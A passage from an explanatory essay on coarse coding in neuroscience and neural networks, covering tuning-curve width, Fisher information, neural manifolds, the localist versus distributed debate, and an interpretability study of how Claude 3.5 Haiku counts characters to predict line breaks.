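Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived this rule for a much wider class of cases. It holds regardless of the exact shape of the tuning curve or the probability distribution of the spikes, and even with some correlated noise between neurons. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain it through slopes. Doubling the width of a bell curve halves its slope, which cuts each neuron's contribution to the Fisher information to a quarter. Twice as many neurons respond on a line, so the total falls by half, but four times as many respond on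 a plane, so the total stays the same.

The 1986 formula for on/off detectors had an exponent of *k* − 1 and measured the number of encodings along a path. Here is what doubling the width of the detectors does under each rule:

| Dimensions | On/off detectors, no noise: encodings | Bell curves with noise: Fisher information | Bell curves with noise: smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | halved | 1.41 times as large |
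| 2 | doubled | unchanged | unchanged |
| 3 | 4 times as many | doubled | 0.71 times as large |
| 6 | 32 times as many | 16 times as much | a quarter as large |

The exponents differ because widening a bell curve flattens its sides, whereas widening an on/off detector's field adds boundary that is just as abrupt. One can check this with noisy detectors that have flat tops and sloping sides of a fixed width. As their fields widen, each detector's slope stays the same, and the number of detectors whose sides cover a given point grows with the surface of the field, as *r*^(*k*−1). The Fisher information therefore grows with the same exponent as for on/off detectors.

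Doubling the number of noiseless on/off detectors halves the error, but doubling the number of noisy detectors reduces it only by a factor of √2, because they give repeated, imperfect measurements.

Narrowing the curves helps only up to a point. With one neuron per degree and a width of 0.1°, a value midway between two preferred values would produce a spike in fewer than one trial in 10,000. The formula no longer applies at that width, because it assumes the curves overlap enough to cover the line evenly.

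*Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves* (Pouget et al., 1999) argues that whether narrow or wide tuning is better depends on how the noise in different neurons is correlated. If the noise shifts the population's activity in the same way as a change in the value would, even a perfect readout will mistake it for such a change, and adding more neurons with the same shared noise won't average it away. The figures of 0.63° and 0.45° assume that the noise is independent across neurons.

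### Where on its tuning curve a detector is useful

For a single neuron with Poisson noise, the Fisher information is the squared slope of its tuning curve divided by its expected response. The slope is zero at the peak of the curve, so a neuron that prefers 50° contributes nothing to distinguishing 50° from a very slightly different direction. If the tuning curves are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10°, neurons whose preferred directions are about 14° away contribute the most.

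Naming detectors after their preferred values can therefore mislead. The "50° detector" is most active at 50°, but small changes around 50° show up mainly in the activity of other detectors. The peak can still be informative. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, report that a different measure, stimulus-specific information, is greatest at the peak for small populations with a lot of noise. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning curves, neuronal variability, and sensory coding*, likewise find that both the peak and the slopes matter, and that their relative importance depends on the experimental context and the amount of variability. A strong response is good evidence of roughly what the value is, and the slopes help to refine that estimate.

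### What broad tuning is good for

Fisher information describes the best possible readout, so it misses some advantages that broad tuning has even for a one-dimensional variable. In *How Receptive Field Parameters Affect Neural Learning*, Mel and Omohundro consider a simpler readout that computes a function of the input as a weighted sum of unit activities. If every unit has the same amount of independent noise, the variance of the noise in the sum is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Replacing one unit with two copies, each at half the weight, leaves the output unchanged but halves that unit's contribution to the variance. Broader fields can have a similar effect, since more units respond to each input and each one needs a smaller weight.

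Wide fields, however, blur the fine detail of the function. Mel and Omohundro therefore proposed starting with a few broad fields, splitting them only where the fit was poor, and then duplicating units where noise remained a problem. In their one-dimensional example, the adaptive layout reached the target error with 173 units, while a uniform layout of narrow fields needed 384. The best width depended on how quickly the function changed in each part of the range. This resembles Hinton and colleagues' condition for coarse coding, that neighbouring values should need similar effects.

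Broad tuning can also speed up learning. Meier, Dang-Nhu and Steger (2020), in *Adaptive Tuning Curve Widths Improve Sample Efficient Learning*, studied two populations of on/off neurons, one for an input and one for an output. Each input turned on a block of neighbouring neurons in the first population. Unreliable connections passed this activity to the second population, where the block of neurons that received the most input became active. The learning rule then used a score for the network's error to strengthen or remove all the connections between the two active blocks. With wider blocks, each trial adjusted more connections.

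A simplified version of the method, with *n* neurons in each population and blocks *w* neurons wide, learns a smooth mapping from one number to another with an error below 3*w*/*n*. The number of trials this takes is proportional to (*n*/*w*)² log *n*. With 1,000 neurons, reducing the block width from 100 to 10 lowers the error bound from 0.3 to 0.03 but requires 100 times as many trials. If the blocks start wide and shrink during training, the same improvement requires about ten times as many trials. Simulations showed the same trade-off between accuracy and training time.

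Meier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some neurons' tuning curves sharpen as animals become familiar with new objects. Their method worked well on tasks with up to four input dimensions, but it required too much computation to scale much further. The advantage also depends on the mapping being smooth, so that a score for one input is informative about nearby inputs. Wide blocks would not help if the mapping were an arbitrary table of answers.

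### The curve that the detectors trace

Together, the tuning curves assign each value of the quantity a point in activation space. If they are continuous, this point moves along a continuous curve as the value gradually changes. Kriegeskorte and Wei call this curve a neural response manifold, and it is the simplest kind of feature manifold. Two quantities that vary independently trace a surface.

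For the three direction units, the curve is a circle. The units' activities always add up to 3, so every pattern lies in the same plane. Each pattern is also about 1.22 from the point (1, 1, 1). As the direction turns through 360°, the pattern goes once around the circle. The pattern for 50° is (1.64, 1.34, 0.02).

Noise pushes the activity pattern off the curve. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, the maximum likelihood readout picks the nearest point on the curve, which is what Saund's least-squares readout does. Suppose noise raises the first unit's activity by 0.2, giving (1.84, 1.34, 0.02). The nearest point on the circle corresponds to about 44.6°, so the error is 5.4°.

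With independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each unit, Fisher information is the square of the distance the pattern moves per unit change in the value. On the three-unit circle, the pattern moves 1.22 per radian (about 57°) of direction. If the noise in each unit has a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest possible error is 0.1/1.22 of a radian, or about 4.7°. Stretching the curve without increasing the noise makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart.

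The speed doesn't determine the curve's overall shape. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this with two neurons whose patterns lie along a straight line, which they bend and then fold in half without changing its length. Neighbouring values remain equally distinguishable, so the Fisher information stays the same. But folding brings the patterns for distant values close together, and with enough noise a readout will confuse them. At worst, different values share the same pattern. For example, two direction units that prefer 0° and 180° give identical activities for 50° and 310°, so their curve doubles back on itself along a straight line. Adding a third unit that prefers 90° separates the two halves into a loop.

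Tuning width affects this shape as well as the speed. With densely spaced Gaussian curves 10 wide, the patterns for values 30 apart are at 95% of the greatest possible distance between patterns. With curves 30 wide, they are at 47%, and the patterns for more distant values are noticeably further apart. Narrow tuning therefore approaches the place code, where 4 was as far from 5 as from 8, and the curve twists through many dimensions as one group of neurons after another becomes active. For a circular quantity such as direction, broad tuning gives something close to a flat circle, which makes the single variable easier to see in the geometry.

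A set of detectors determines a curve, but different sets can trace curves of the same shape. Rotating a curve in activation space preserves the distances between its points but changes what each unit responds to. For example, the three-unit circle can be rotated until it lies parallel to the plane of two axes. One unit then follows the cosine of the direction, another follows its sine, and the third stays constant. The original detectors had preferred directions of 0°, 120° and 240°, while the rotated circle has only two detectors, at 0° and 90°. A hundred units with evenly spaced preferred directions and suitably weaker responses would also trace the same circle, in a hundred-dimensional space.

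Kriegeskorte and Wei describe each unit's tuning curve as the projection of the manifold onto that unit's axis. Different sets of axes can give tuning curves with quite different shapes, but the distances between patterns stay the same. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, all of these populations allow equally good discrimination between any two values. Poisson noise doesn't meet that condition because a neuron's variability depends on its firing rate, but taking the square root of each response approximately corrects for this.

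The distances between patterns therefore determine how well a readout could distinguish any two directions, but not how many detectors there are or which directions they prefer. They also don't determine whether a few selective neurons carry the information about a given distinction or many neurons share it.

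## The view that the two descriptions are levels of one code

Many different sets of detectors can trace the same curve, much as many different circuits can perform the same addition. On the levels view, the detectors are the mechanism and representing a quantity is its function, so both descriptions can be true at once.

Hinton and colleagues took a similar position near the start of their 1986 chapter. At the time, psychologists and AI researchers represented knowledge with abstract schemes such as semantic networks, which link concepts in a graph, and production systems, which apply if-then rules. Hinton and colleagues thought it more fruitful to regard distributed representations as one way of implementing these schemes in parallel networks, and wrong to regard them as an alternative.

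Hinton and colleagues, however, expected higher-level constructs to be only approximate descriptions of the networks that implement them. A network with distributed representations can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant, and an abstract formalism does not easily capture this. Some of a network's abilities can still carry over to the higher level. For example, such a network easily retrieves a memory from a partial description, so a psychologist who assumes this kind of network may treat retrieval as a single basic step, even though a conventional computer generally needs a massive search to do the same.

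These remarks were about concepts and rules, and applying them to quantities is a further step. The chapter's analysis of coarse coding shows how precisely the units encode a dot's position, but not whether later parts of the network use that position rather than the separate units.

### Rules that connect the levels

Eliasmith and Anderson (2003), in *Neural Engineering*, gave the two levels a mathematical form. They call the activities of neurons basic representations, and quantities such as eye position higher-level representations. An encoding rule gives the activities for each value of the quantity, and a decoding rule recovers the value from the activities. When the quantity has the value *x*, the activity of neuron *i* is

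*a*ᵢ(*x*) = *G*ᵢ(αᵢ*x* + *J*ᵢ),

where *J*ᵢ is a constant background current, αᵢ converts *x* into an input current, and *G*ᵢ is the neuron's response to the total. This is the neuron's tuning curve. The decoding rule is a weighted sum with one weight φᵢ for each neuron:

x̂ = *a*₁(*x*)φ₁ + *a*₂(*x*)φ₂ + … + *a*ₙ(*x*)φₙ.

Suppose *x* runs from −1 to 1, and two neurons fire at 50 + 50*x* and 50 − 50*x* spikes per second. With decoding weights of 0.01 and −0.01, the weighted sum of the firing rates is exactly *x*. At *x* = 0.4, for example, the neurons fire at 70 and 30 spikes per second, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

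Real tuning curves are not straight lines, so the sum usually only approximates *x*. Eliasmith and Anderson choose the weights that minimise the average squared error, (*x* − x̂)², plus σ² times the sum of the squared weights, where σ² is the variance of the noise in each neuron. The second term keeps the weights small, since large weights would amplify the noise. In their simulation of the neurons that control horizontal eye position, about 100 neurons with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 1 represented the position with a typical error of about 1%. These neurons have ramp-shaped tuning curves, which resemble a thermometer code, but the same rules apply to bell-shaped curves.

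The decoding weights do not exist as separate parts of the brain. Suppose a later neuron needs an input of 30*x*. Multiplying the decoding weights by 30 gives connection weights of 0.3 and −0.3, and the two neurons can then drive the later one directly. No single connection carries *x*. An observer also cannot recover the decoding weight from a connection weight of 0.3, because 0.01 × 30 and 0.02 × 15 both equal 0.3. Eliasmith and Anderson accept this. They think neural systems can work perfectly well without keeping encoding and decoding separate, but that the distinction is extremely useful for understanding how those systems work.

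Eliasmith and Anderson require later processes to extract the quantity, so that the variable does not exist only for the analyst. If a neuron fires most strongly to faces at a certain angle, but the rest of the brain uses its activity to work out where the eyes are pointing, they would say that the neuron represents the orientation of the eyes.

The requirement still leaves some choice about what a population represents. If a population encodes eye velocity, one set of decoding weights recovers the velocity and another recovers its square. Eliasmith and Anderson take the population to represent the quantity from which the other decoded quantities follow. If that doesn't decide between the candidates, they prefer the quantity used in physics. They regard all such claims as hypotheses that only a fairly complete theory of the brain would settle.

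Their model of how the eyes hold still gives a measure of how closely the levels can match. A population in the brainstem feeds its activity back to itself, and so retains the eye position after the command to move has ended. The variable description is simple: the position changes at the commanded velocity and stays the same when the command is zero. In the neurons, each trip around the loop amounts to decoding the position and encoding it again, with a small error. If the loop returns a fraction *A* of the position and the synapses have a time constant τ, the position decays with a time constant of

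τ / (1 − *A*).

With τ at 0.1 seconds, a loop that returns 99% of the position has a time constant of 10 seconds, about the same as in goldfish. The human average of 70 seconds would require the loop to return about 99.86%.

The error also varies with eye position. In the model, the decoded position matches the true one at only a few points, and the eye drifts towards every second point. The variable description approximates the eye's behaviour well, and the neurons' tuning curves explain the remaining differences.

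### Three meanings of "compatible"

Two descriptions may be compatible because they are translations of each other, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each state in either description then corresponds to exactly one state in the other. Williams's row of ten units with one adjacent active pair meets this standard, since its nine patterns match nine positions.

Most coarse codes don't allow exact translation between the two descriptions. Edges at 25° and 35° turn on the same three of the six edge detectors, so the pattern doesn't identify a single orientation. With the three graded direction units, noise prevents an exact translation. The noisy pattern (1.84, 1.34, 0.02) decodes to 44.6°, but encoding 44.6° gives a noiseless pattern of about (1.71, 1.25, 0.04).

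Two descriptions may also be compatible because one level implements the other, as a computer's circuits implement a program. Many circuit states can count as the same program state, so losing detail at the higher level doesn't count against this view. But each lower-level state must determine a single higher-level state, and the lower-level steps must lead to the states that the higher-level rules prescribe. Ballard's squaring network comes close, since activities that represent 3.7 lead to activities that represent roughly its square. If the later units responded only to the most active value unit, the network would behave as if the number were 4, and 3.7 would appear only in an analyst's readout of the activities.

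The remaining possibility is that one description approximates the other to within some stated error. This standard is the easiest to meet, but it does not require both descriptions to be true. A surveyor who wrongly assumes that the earth is flat will still measure distances across a town almost perfectly.

The mathematics of coarse coding shows that a population of discrete detectors can approximate a continuous quantity, often with a formula for the error. It also shows that each pattern of activity fixes a value or a narrow range of values, which is one of two things implementation requires. The other is that the network uses the code as a quantity, which depends on the connections leading out of the population. Hinton and colleagues' condition that neighbouring values should need similar effects limits what those connections can do with a coarse code, but one has to examine a working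 network to find out whether it uses the code as a quantity.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The prediction depends on the number of characters in the current line, the width limit and the length of the next word. But the model receives text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and these numbers don't indicate how many characters each word or part contains.

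In one test prompt, the limit is about 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word takes up ten characters, so it doesn't fit, and the model correctly predicts a line break. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

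They then searched the 10 million features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, for features related to the count. For each feature, they plotted its average activity against the number of characters so far in the line. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Two or three neighbouring features were active at a time, and the curves became wider as the count rose. This is a coarse code for a single quantity. For example, two features that were active at the end of the aluminum prompt responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. When both are active, the count is between about 45 and 55, and their relative strengths narrow it further.

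Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's activity vectors in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve in activation space, and six directions captured 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the vectors from the ten features alone produced a similar curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a simpler readout, a linear probe that estimates the count as a weighted sum of activities. It accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count (*R*² = 0.985). Their 150 classification probes, one for each count, had a typical error of about 5 characters. The linear probe may have been about as precise, since an *R*² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of 5.3 characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. The researchers caution that the linear probe's success does not mean that the model represents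 the count along a straight line.

To test whether the model uses the curve, they zeroed its activity along the curve's main directions in one early layer. This made predictions much worse than removing the same number of random directions did, but only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise experiment on the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the original count and added the average for a different count, on the last two tokens and in three adjacent layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector was enough.

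Unlike a readout, these experiments show that the model's output depends on the activity that carries the count. But both descriptions predict the results, so the experiments do not favour either one. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for 20 moves the pattern along the curve, and it also turns some of the ten features off and others on.

### Why the curve ripples

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between two other ways of representing 150 character counts. One is to space the counts equally along a straight line from the origin. The vector for 150 characters would then be 150 times as long as the vector for one, which causes problems in a language model because it repeatedly rescales its vectors. Squeezing the points together would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish. The other way is to give each count its own perpendicular direction, which would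 use up 150 dimensions. Points on a curve can have similar lengths and still lie well apart.

Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. A few dimensions can't achieve this exactly, and the best approximation has ripples. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate this with points around a circle, where the best approximation consists of the slowest waves that fit around it. In a simple version with five equally weighted dimensions, the similarity of two points an angle θ apart is

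(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

| Angle between the points | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 36° | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.00 |
| 108° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0.00 |
| 180° | 0.20 |

The similarity falls to zero, goes negative and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in the average vectors, the probes and the feature directions. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others.

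Both descriptions can account for the ringing. In the geometric description, it comes from fitting a sharply bending curve into a few dimensions. In the feature description, it is interference between feature directions that share too few dimensions.

### Comparing two counts by rotation

The model also has to compare the current count with the line width. Each line-break token carries the width of the line it ended, and these widths lie on a second curve with its own features. Attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, make the comparison. How much a head takes from an earlier token depends on how well a vector calculated from that token matches one calculated from the current token.

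Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. As a simplified example, suppose both curves are the same circle, each character takes up 2°, and a head rotates the current count forward by 10°. A count of 45 then matches a width of 50 best, and a count of 75 matches a width of 80. The head responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width.

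This would not work if each quantity were represented by a single number. Multiplying the count by the width gives 2,250 for 45 and 50 but 6,000 for 75 and 80, although both pairs differ by 5. The product keeps growing with either number instead of peaking at the right difference. This is one reason for the extra dimensions. The curve also needs a suitable shape, because a linear operation cannot slide an arbitrary twisting curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues show that a linear operation can do this for curves built from waves around a circle, and that the model's curve is fairly close to this form.

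The model combines several such heads with different offsets. One head produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so it could not distinguish these counts alone. The other heads' outputs vary most over different ranges, and the sum of the outputs distinguishes all the relevant values. The heads therefore act as broad, overlapping detectors for the number of characters remaining.

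Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. Adding the two vectors gives each combination its own point, and a flat boundary separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary would rank a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

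The rotation supports the levels view more than the tuning curves alone do. "Break the line if the next word is longer than the space left" is a rule about quantities, and Gurnee and colleagues traced its main steps in the model's weights. The mathematics of coarse coding leaves open this part of implementation, which is how a network carries out rules about the quantities it encodes.

They used a kind of visual illusion to show that the implementation is imperfect. In listings of changes to computer code, the symbol @@ marks the start of a section, and some of the heads that measure line length also attend to it. Inserting @@ into the aluminum prompt drew these heads partly away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, even though the line length stayed the same. The rule about quantities therefore does not predict the disruption, which is consistent with the 1986 proviso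 that higher-level descriptions are approximate.

### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues describe the features and the curve as dual, meaning that they are two views of the same object. In the feature view, the count is represented by which of the ten features are active and how strongly, and an attention head compares the count with the width through weights between count features and width features. In the geometric view, the count is a position on a curve and the comparison is a rotation.

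They argue that the feature description breaks the model into needlessly many pieces, and call the extra effort of understanding it a "complexity tax". If ten features also covered the line width, describing one head could take up to 100 weights between pairs of features. The geometric description needs little more than the two curves and an offset.

The team still needed the features to find the curve. They first tried probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for a mixture of token position and line width, which the model does not represent cleanly, and partly because they had not expected line width to appear only on line-break tokens. A dictionary doesn't require choosing a variable in advance, and its features led the team to the right quantities. Even so, the features looked like dozens of vague line-break detectors until the team tested them on the specially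 wrapped text.

Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the two descriptions are sometimes equivalent. Studying the curve is practical when the variable is already known and easy to measure, like a number of characters, but it takes researchers a lot of time and becomes difficult to do correctly for concepts with no obvious scale. The team used only features to study the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum". They also released maps of the features involved in the same task in two other models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

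### How exact the equivalence is

Even for the character count, the ten features describe the representation completely only "modulo reconstruction error", that is, apart from errors in the rebuilt vectors. The kinks in the rebuilt curve are a visible part of that error. By the standards above, the two descriptions approximate each other closely but are not translations.

The curve passes through averages, so the 95% figure covers only the variance among 150 average vectors, not all the variation from one token to the next. Individual patterns scatter around the curve, as the probes' typical error of 5 characters suggests. A position on the curve also leaves out the size of the pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the model's confidence in the count. They account for size by including every scaled copy of the curve in the feature manifold, which makes the manifold a surface.

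The features respond to more than the count. Three of them covered roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at every line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the width limit. Two tokens with the same count can therefore activate different features. An analyst could reduce the mismatch by adding line width as a second variable, but would then no longer be describing a single quantity.

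There is also evidence that the match is more than a convenient fit. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided this curve in much the same way, although a larger dictionary could have split it among more features with narrower tuning curves. They call the division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the features develop. This makes the ten features look less like an accident of one dictionary, but the comparison covers only one model and one family of methods.

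None of this refutes the levels view, since an implementation can have small errors and still be an implementation. But it is still unclear which description approximates the other. In the abstract of the archival version of their paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) write that the model represents counts on curves "discretized by sparse feature families", which suggests that the curve is the real representation and the features are pieces of it. In their discussion, they also allow that features may give "a true description of model computation", in which case the curve is a simpler way of understanding what the features describe.

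## The view that the detectors are the real features

On another view, a network contains a set of detectors, each with its own meaning and connections, and "the variable" is an observer's summary of them. For the six edge detectors, a full account lists which three units are on, what turned them on and what they do to the next layer. Saying that the edge lies between 20° and 40° adds nothing, because this follows from which units are on.

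### From the neuron doctrine to the localists

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow gave this view its classic form in his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*, which set out five "speculative dogmas" about how single nerve cells relate to perception. The first is that describing what a cell transmits to other cells, and how it responds to their influence, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*). If that is right, a description in terms of continuous variables adds nothing essential.

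Barlow also held that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. He took rapid firing to mean high certainty that the neuron's trigger feature is present. Ballard later treated the output of a value unit similarly, as confidence in one fixed value. On this reading, a strong response from a 30° detector and a weaker one from a 60° detector represent higher confidence in 30° and lower confidence in 60°, and nothing in the layer represents 40°.

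The vision scientist David Marr objected to the first dogma in an imagined conversation at the end of his book *Vision*. He agreed that nothing else is looking at what the cells are doing, but thought the dogma left out the theory of what the system computes. In the same way, a list of every switch in a pocket calculator would not explain why it shows 95 when someone enters 36 + 59. But this objection is about what an explanation needs, so someone could accept it and still hold that only the cells are really there.

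Psychologists argued over a related idea, the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that stands for one's grandmother. Bowers defended it in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009). He argued that localist models, which have units dedicated to particular words, faces or objects, explain single-cell recordings better than the distributed representations that connectionist networks often learn.

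Localists accept that a grandmother cell can also respond to other people. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, Page (2017) requires only that each familiar item of the relevant type has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. His example is a cell for his great-aunt, who looked like his grandmother. The cell would respond quite strongly to a picture of his grandmother but not to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Its activity therefore helps to distinguish his grandmother from Giant Haystacks, although the cell represents neither of them.

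Page used this point against a 1996 study by Abbott, Rolls and Tovee, who recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys. They estimated that *N* neurons can represent about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50% accuracy, which gives about 7 faces for three neurons and 110 for thirteen. They took this exponential growth as evidence that the code was "truly distributed". Page replied that localist units would produce the same growth, since each unit's weaker responses carry partly independent information about the other faces. He simulated a localist network with 110 faces, each described by 50 numbers, and reproduced the pattern.

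A population of detectors can be far more informative than any single detector, even if each one represents one thing. The precision that detectors achieve together in a coarse code therefore does not refute the view that the detectors are the real features.

### Whether a coarse code is distributed

Page was writing about faces and words, but one can apply his definition to a quantity. A code is then localist if every value has its own unit that peaks there, no matter how broad the tuning curves are. A row of 180 units, with one peak at each whole degree of orientation, is localist for whole degrees. The three direction units are not, because none of them peaks at 50°, for example. Coarse codes that save units, such as the offset grids, are not localist either, because most positions have no cell of their own.

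Bowers himself classifies coarse coding as distributed. His definition, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, requires a localist unit to stand for a single familiar item and to play no direct part in representing any other. The 30° edge detector fails because it also helps represent edges at 0° and 60°.

Roy (2012) takes a stronger position in *A theory of the brain*. He counts a cell as localist if its activity has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, and his examples include orientation-selective cells in the visual cortex. By this standard, all six edge detectors are localist, because each one's activity indicates an edge in its range, whatever the other five are doing.

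Roy's evidence includes an experiment in which epilepsy patients controlled a blend of two images through four of their own neurons, each chosen because it responded selectively to a different image. Patients tried to make one image clearer by thinking about it, and succeeded in 596 of 864 trials (69%). Roy concludes that the firing of one cell revealed what the patient was thinking about. But each trial involved only two known images. The 30° detector could likewise distinguish an edge at 30° from one at 120° without standing for 30° in particular.

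*Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) replies to Bowers. It starts from the definitions in the 1986 chapter, which McClelland co-wrote. Under those definitions, a representation is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. The paper's example is a network that recognises four-letter words, with separate units for strokes, letters and words. The letter layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, since "time" turns on four letter units and each of them also turns on for other words. Roy uses the same network to argue that the letter units are localist, because each has a clear label no matter how many words turn it on.

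The edge detectors are also both local and distributed, since they are local relative to six overlapping ranges and distributed relative to the orientations within them. Roy's standard uses the ranges and Bowers's uses the orientations, so Roy and Bowers can disagree about whether to call the detectors local or distributed while agreeing about everything the layer does.

Plaut and McClelland doubt that a localist has a principled way to choose which things get their own units. A person can recognise a piece of toast he has never seen before, so the unit that recognises it must stand for a class of objects. But toast varies in its bread, browning and butter, and wherever the localist stops subdividing, a single unit will cover differences that matter in some context. If instead every remembered piece of toast has its own unit, and many of these units help to recognise the next piece, the knowledge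 is spread across the group.

The problem is worse for a continuous quantity such as orientation, because orientations shade into one another, while grandmothers are separate individuals. Nothing about orientation determines whether a unit that peaks at 30° stands for exactly 30°, for 25° to 35°, or for its whole receptive field.

### What would count as evidence

Bowers distinguished whether a neuron "codes for more than one thing" from whether it responds to more than one, and wrote that only the first matters. Plaut and McClelland interpret this as a claim about knowledge, which is stored in a network's connections, whereas recordings measure activity. In the word network, only the connections between the unit for "time" and its letters store the fact that "time" is a word, so without that unit the network no longer treats "time" as a word.

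The same test gives a different result for the edge detectors. If the 30° detector is lost, the other five still place a 30° edge between 20° and 40°, because the 0° and 60° detectors are both on only in that range. The layer becomes less precise elsewhere. For example, it used to place a 60° edge between 50° and 70°, and now places it between 50° and 80°. So the layer's ability to locate a 30° edge does not depend on the 30° detector. This assumes a readout that takes the loss into account. A later unit with fixed connections would lack the detector's input throughout its 80° range.

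Plaut and McClelland also argue that no recording can prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, since nobody can test it on everything. They cite a study of 850 temporal-lobe neurons in which one neuron responded strongly to only one of 27 faces and weakly to another. That neuron might also have responded to faces outside the 27, or it might have responded to a distinctive part of the face. They also cite an estimate that each neuron in the human medial temporal lobe may respond to 50 to 150 objects.

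Localists expect neurons to give weaker responses to many objects. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers stresses that the theory is about how the brain codes familiar items, and that nobody ever proposed that individual neurons code novel faces. Bowers, Martin and Gale also argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* (2019) that the issue is how people identify familiar stimuli. To satisfy them, evidence must therefore connect a neuron's peak response to identification. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* identifies practical obstacles to settling the matter from recordings, including noisy responses, arbitrary thresholds and fuzzy boundaries between categories.

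Both sides have cited place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a certain location, as evidence. Roy lists them among the cells with a meaning of their own. Plaut and McClelland point out that in rodents the same neuron can have completely separate place fields in two very similar environments. Its firing therefore indicates a location only to someone who already knows which environment the animal is in. If other neurons supply that information, the cell does not meet Roy's requirement that its meaning be independent of their activity, though its firing still indicates a location within a single environment.

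Roy, Perlovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Representation in the Brain*, summarise Jonathan Edwards's compromise, in which the signals arriving at a neuron form a distributed representation but the neuron that receives and interprets them is localist. Edwards holds that a collection of signals needs a "consumer". For the edge detectors, the consumer would be a unit in the next layer, which receives six separate signals rather than a value for orientation. This fits the detector view, but the unit's response may depend only on the orientation that the signals jointly determine, so identifying the consumer does not settle whether the detectors or the orientation is the real feature.

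### A network whose units resist labels

The detector view is most persuasive when each detector has a label that makes sense. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) studied a small network whose detectors often lacked sensible labels. The network answered questions about family trees, such as who Victoria's father is. There were 52 questions about each of six families, whose trees had identical structures, for a total of 312. The network had six hidden units, each with a bell-shaped response.

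Piercey and Dawson plotted each hidden unit's activity for all 312 questions. The points fell into distinct bands, and they looked for properties shared by all the questions in each band. Two units mostly indicated which family a question was about. The bands of the other four usually corresponded to odd collections of relationships. One band contained 36 questions, some about the husbands or wives of certain first-generation people and others about the parents of certain second-generation people. Another contained 240 questions, for which they could find no defining property.

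The question about Victoria's father falls into these four bands:

| Hidden unit | Questions in the band | What the questions have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | The answer is not an aunt or uncle |
| 2 | 12 | They ask for the mother or father of the woman in Victoria's place in the tree |
| 3 | 36 | They ask for certain spouses or parents |
| 5 | 156 | The answer is male |

No single one of these bands identifies Victoria's father, but he is the only person in the tree who fits all four. A question about her mother produces the same bands in units 1, 2 and 3 but a different one in unit 5. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding because broad sets overlap on one person. The network codes separate people rather than a continuous quantity, so the example tests how well one can label detectors but offers no continuous variable as an alternative to them.

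Even the clear labels were less informative than they seemed. Each of the two family units has a band that contains only questions about Family 5, so an analyst could read "Family 5" from either one. But Piercey and Dawson say that the second unit could not produce the correct family name if the first were removed, so the output units need both.

Piercey and Dawson concluded that how a network combines its features matters as much as what they stand for. Bowers, however, cites an earlier study of such bands, which Dawson co-wrote, as support for the plausibility of grandmother cells. The bands do show that single units can carry interpretable information, but in the family-tree network most of the interpretations are of little use until someone combines them.

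### Features found without naming the variable

A defender of detectors can respond that the real detectors are directions in activation space, and that looking for them in single units was a mistake. Dictionary features are the current candidates for these directions.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) stated this view as a hypothesis in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, proposing that features are the basic units of computation in a language model, as cells are the building blocks of living things. Barlow had made a similar claim about neurons. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model later used for the character-counting example.

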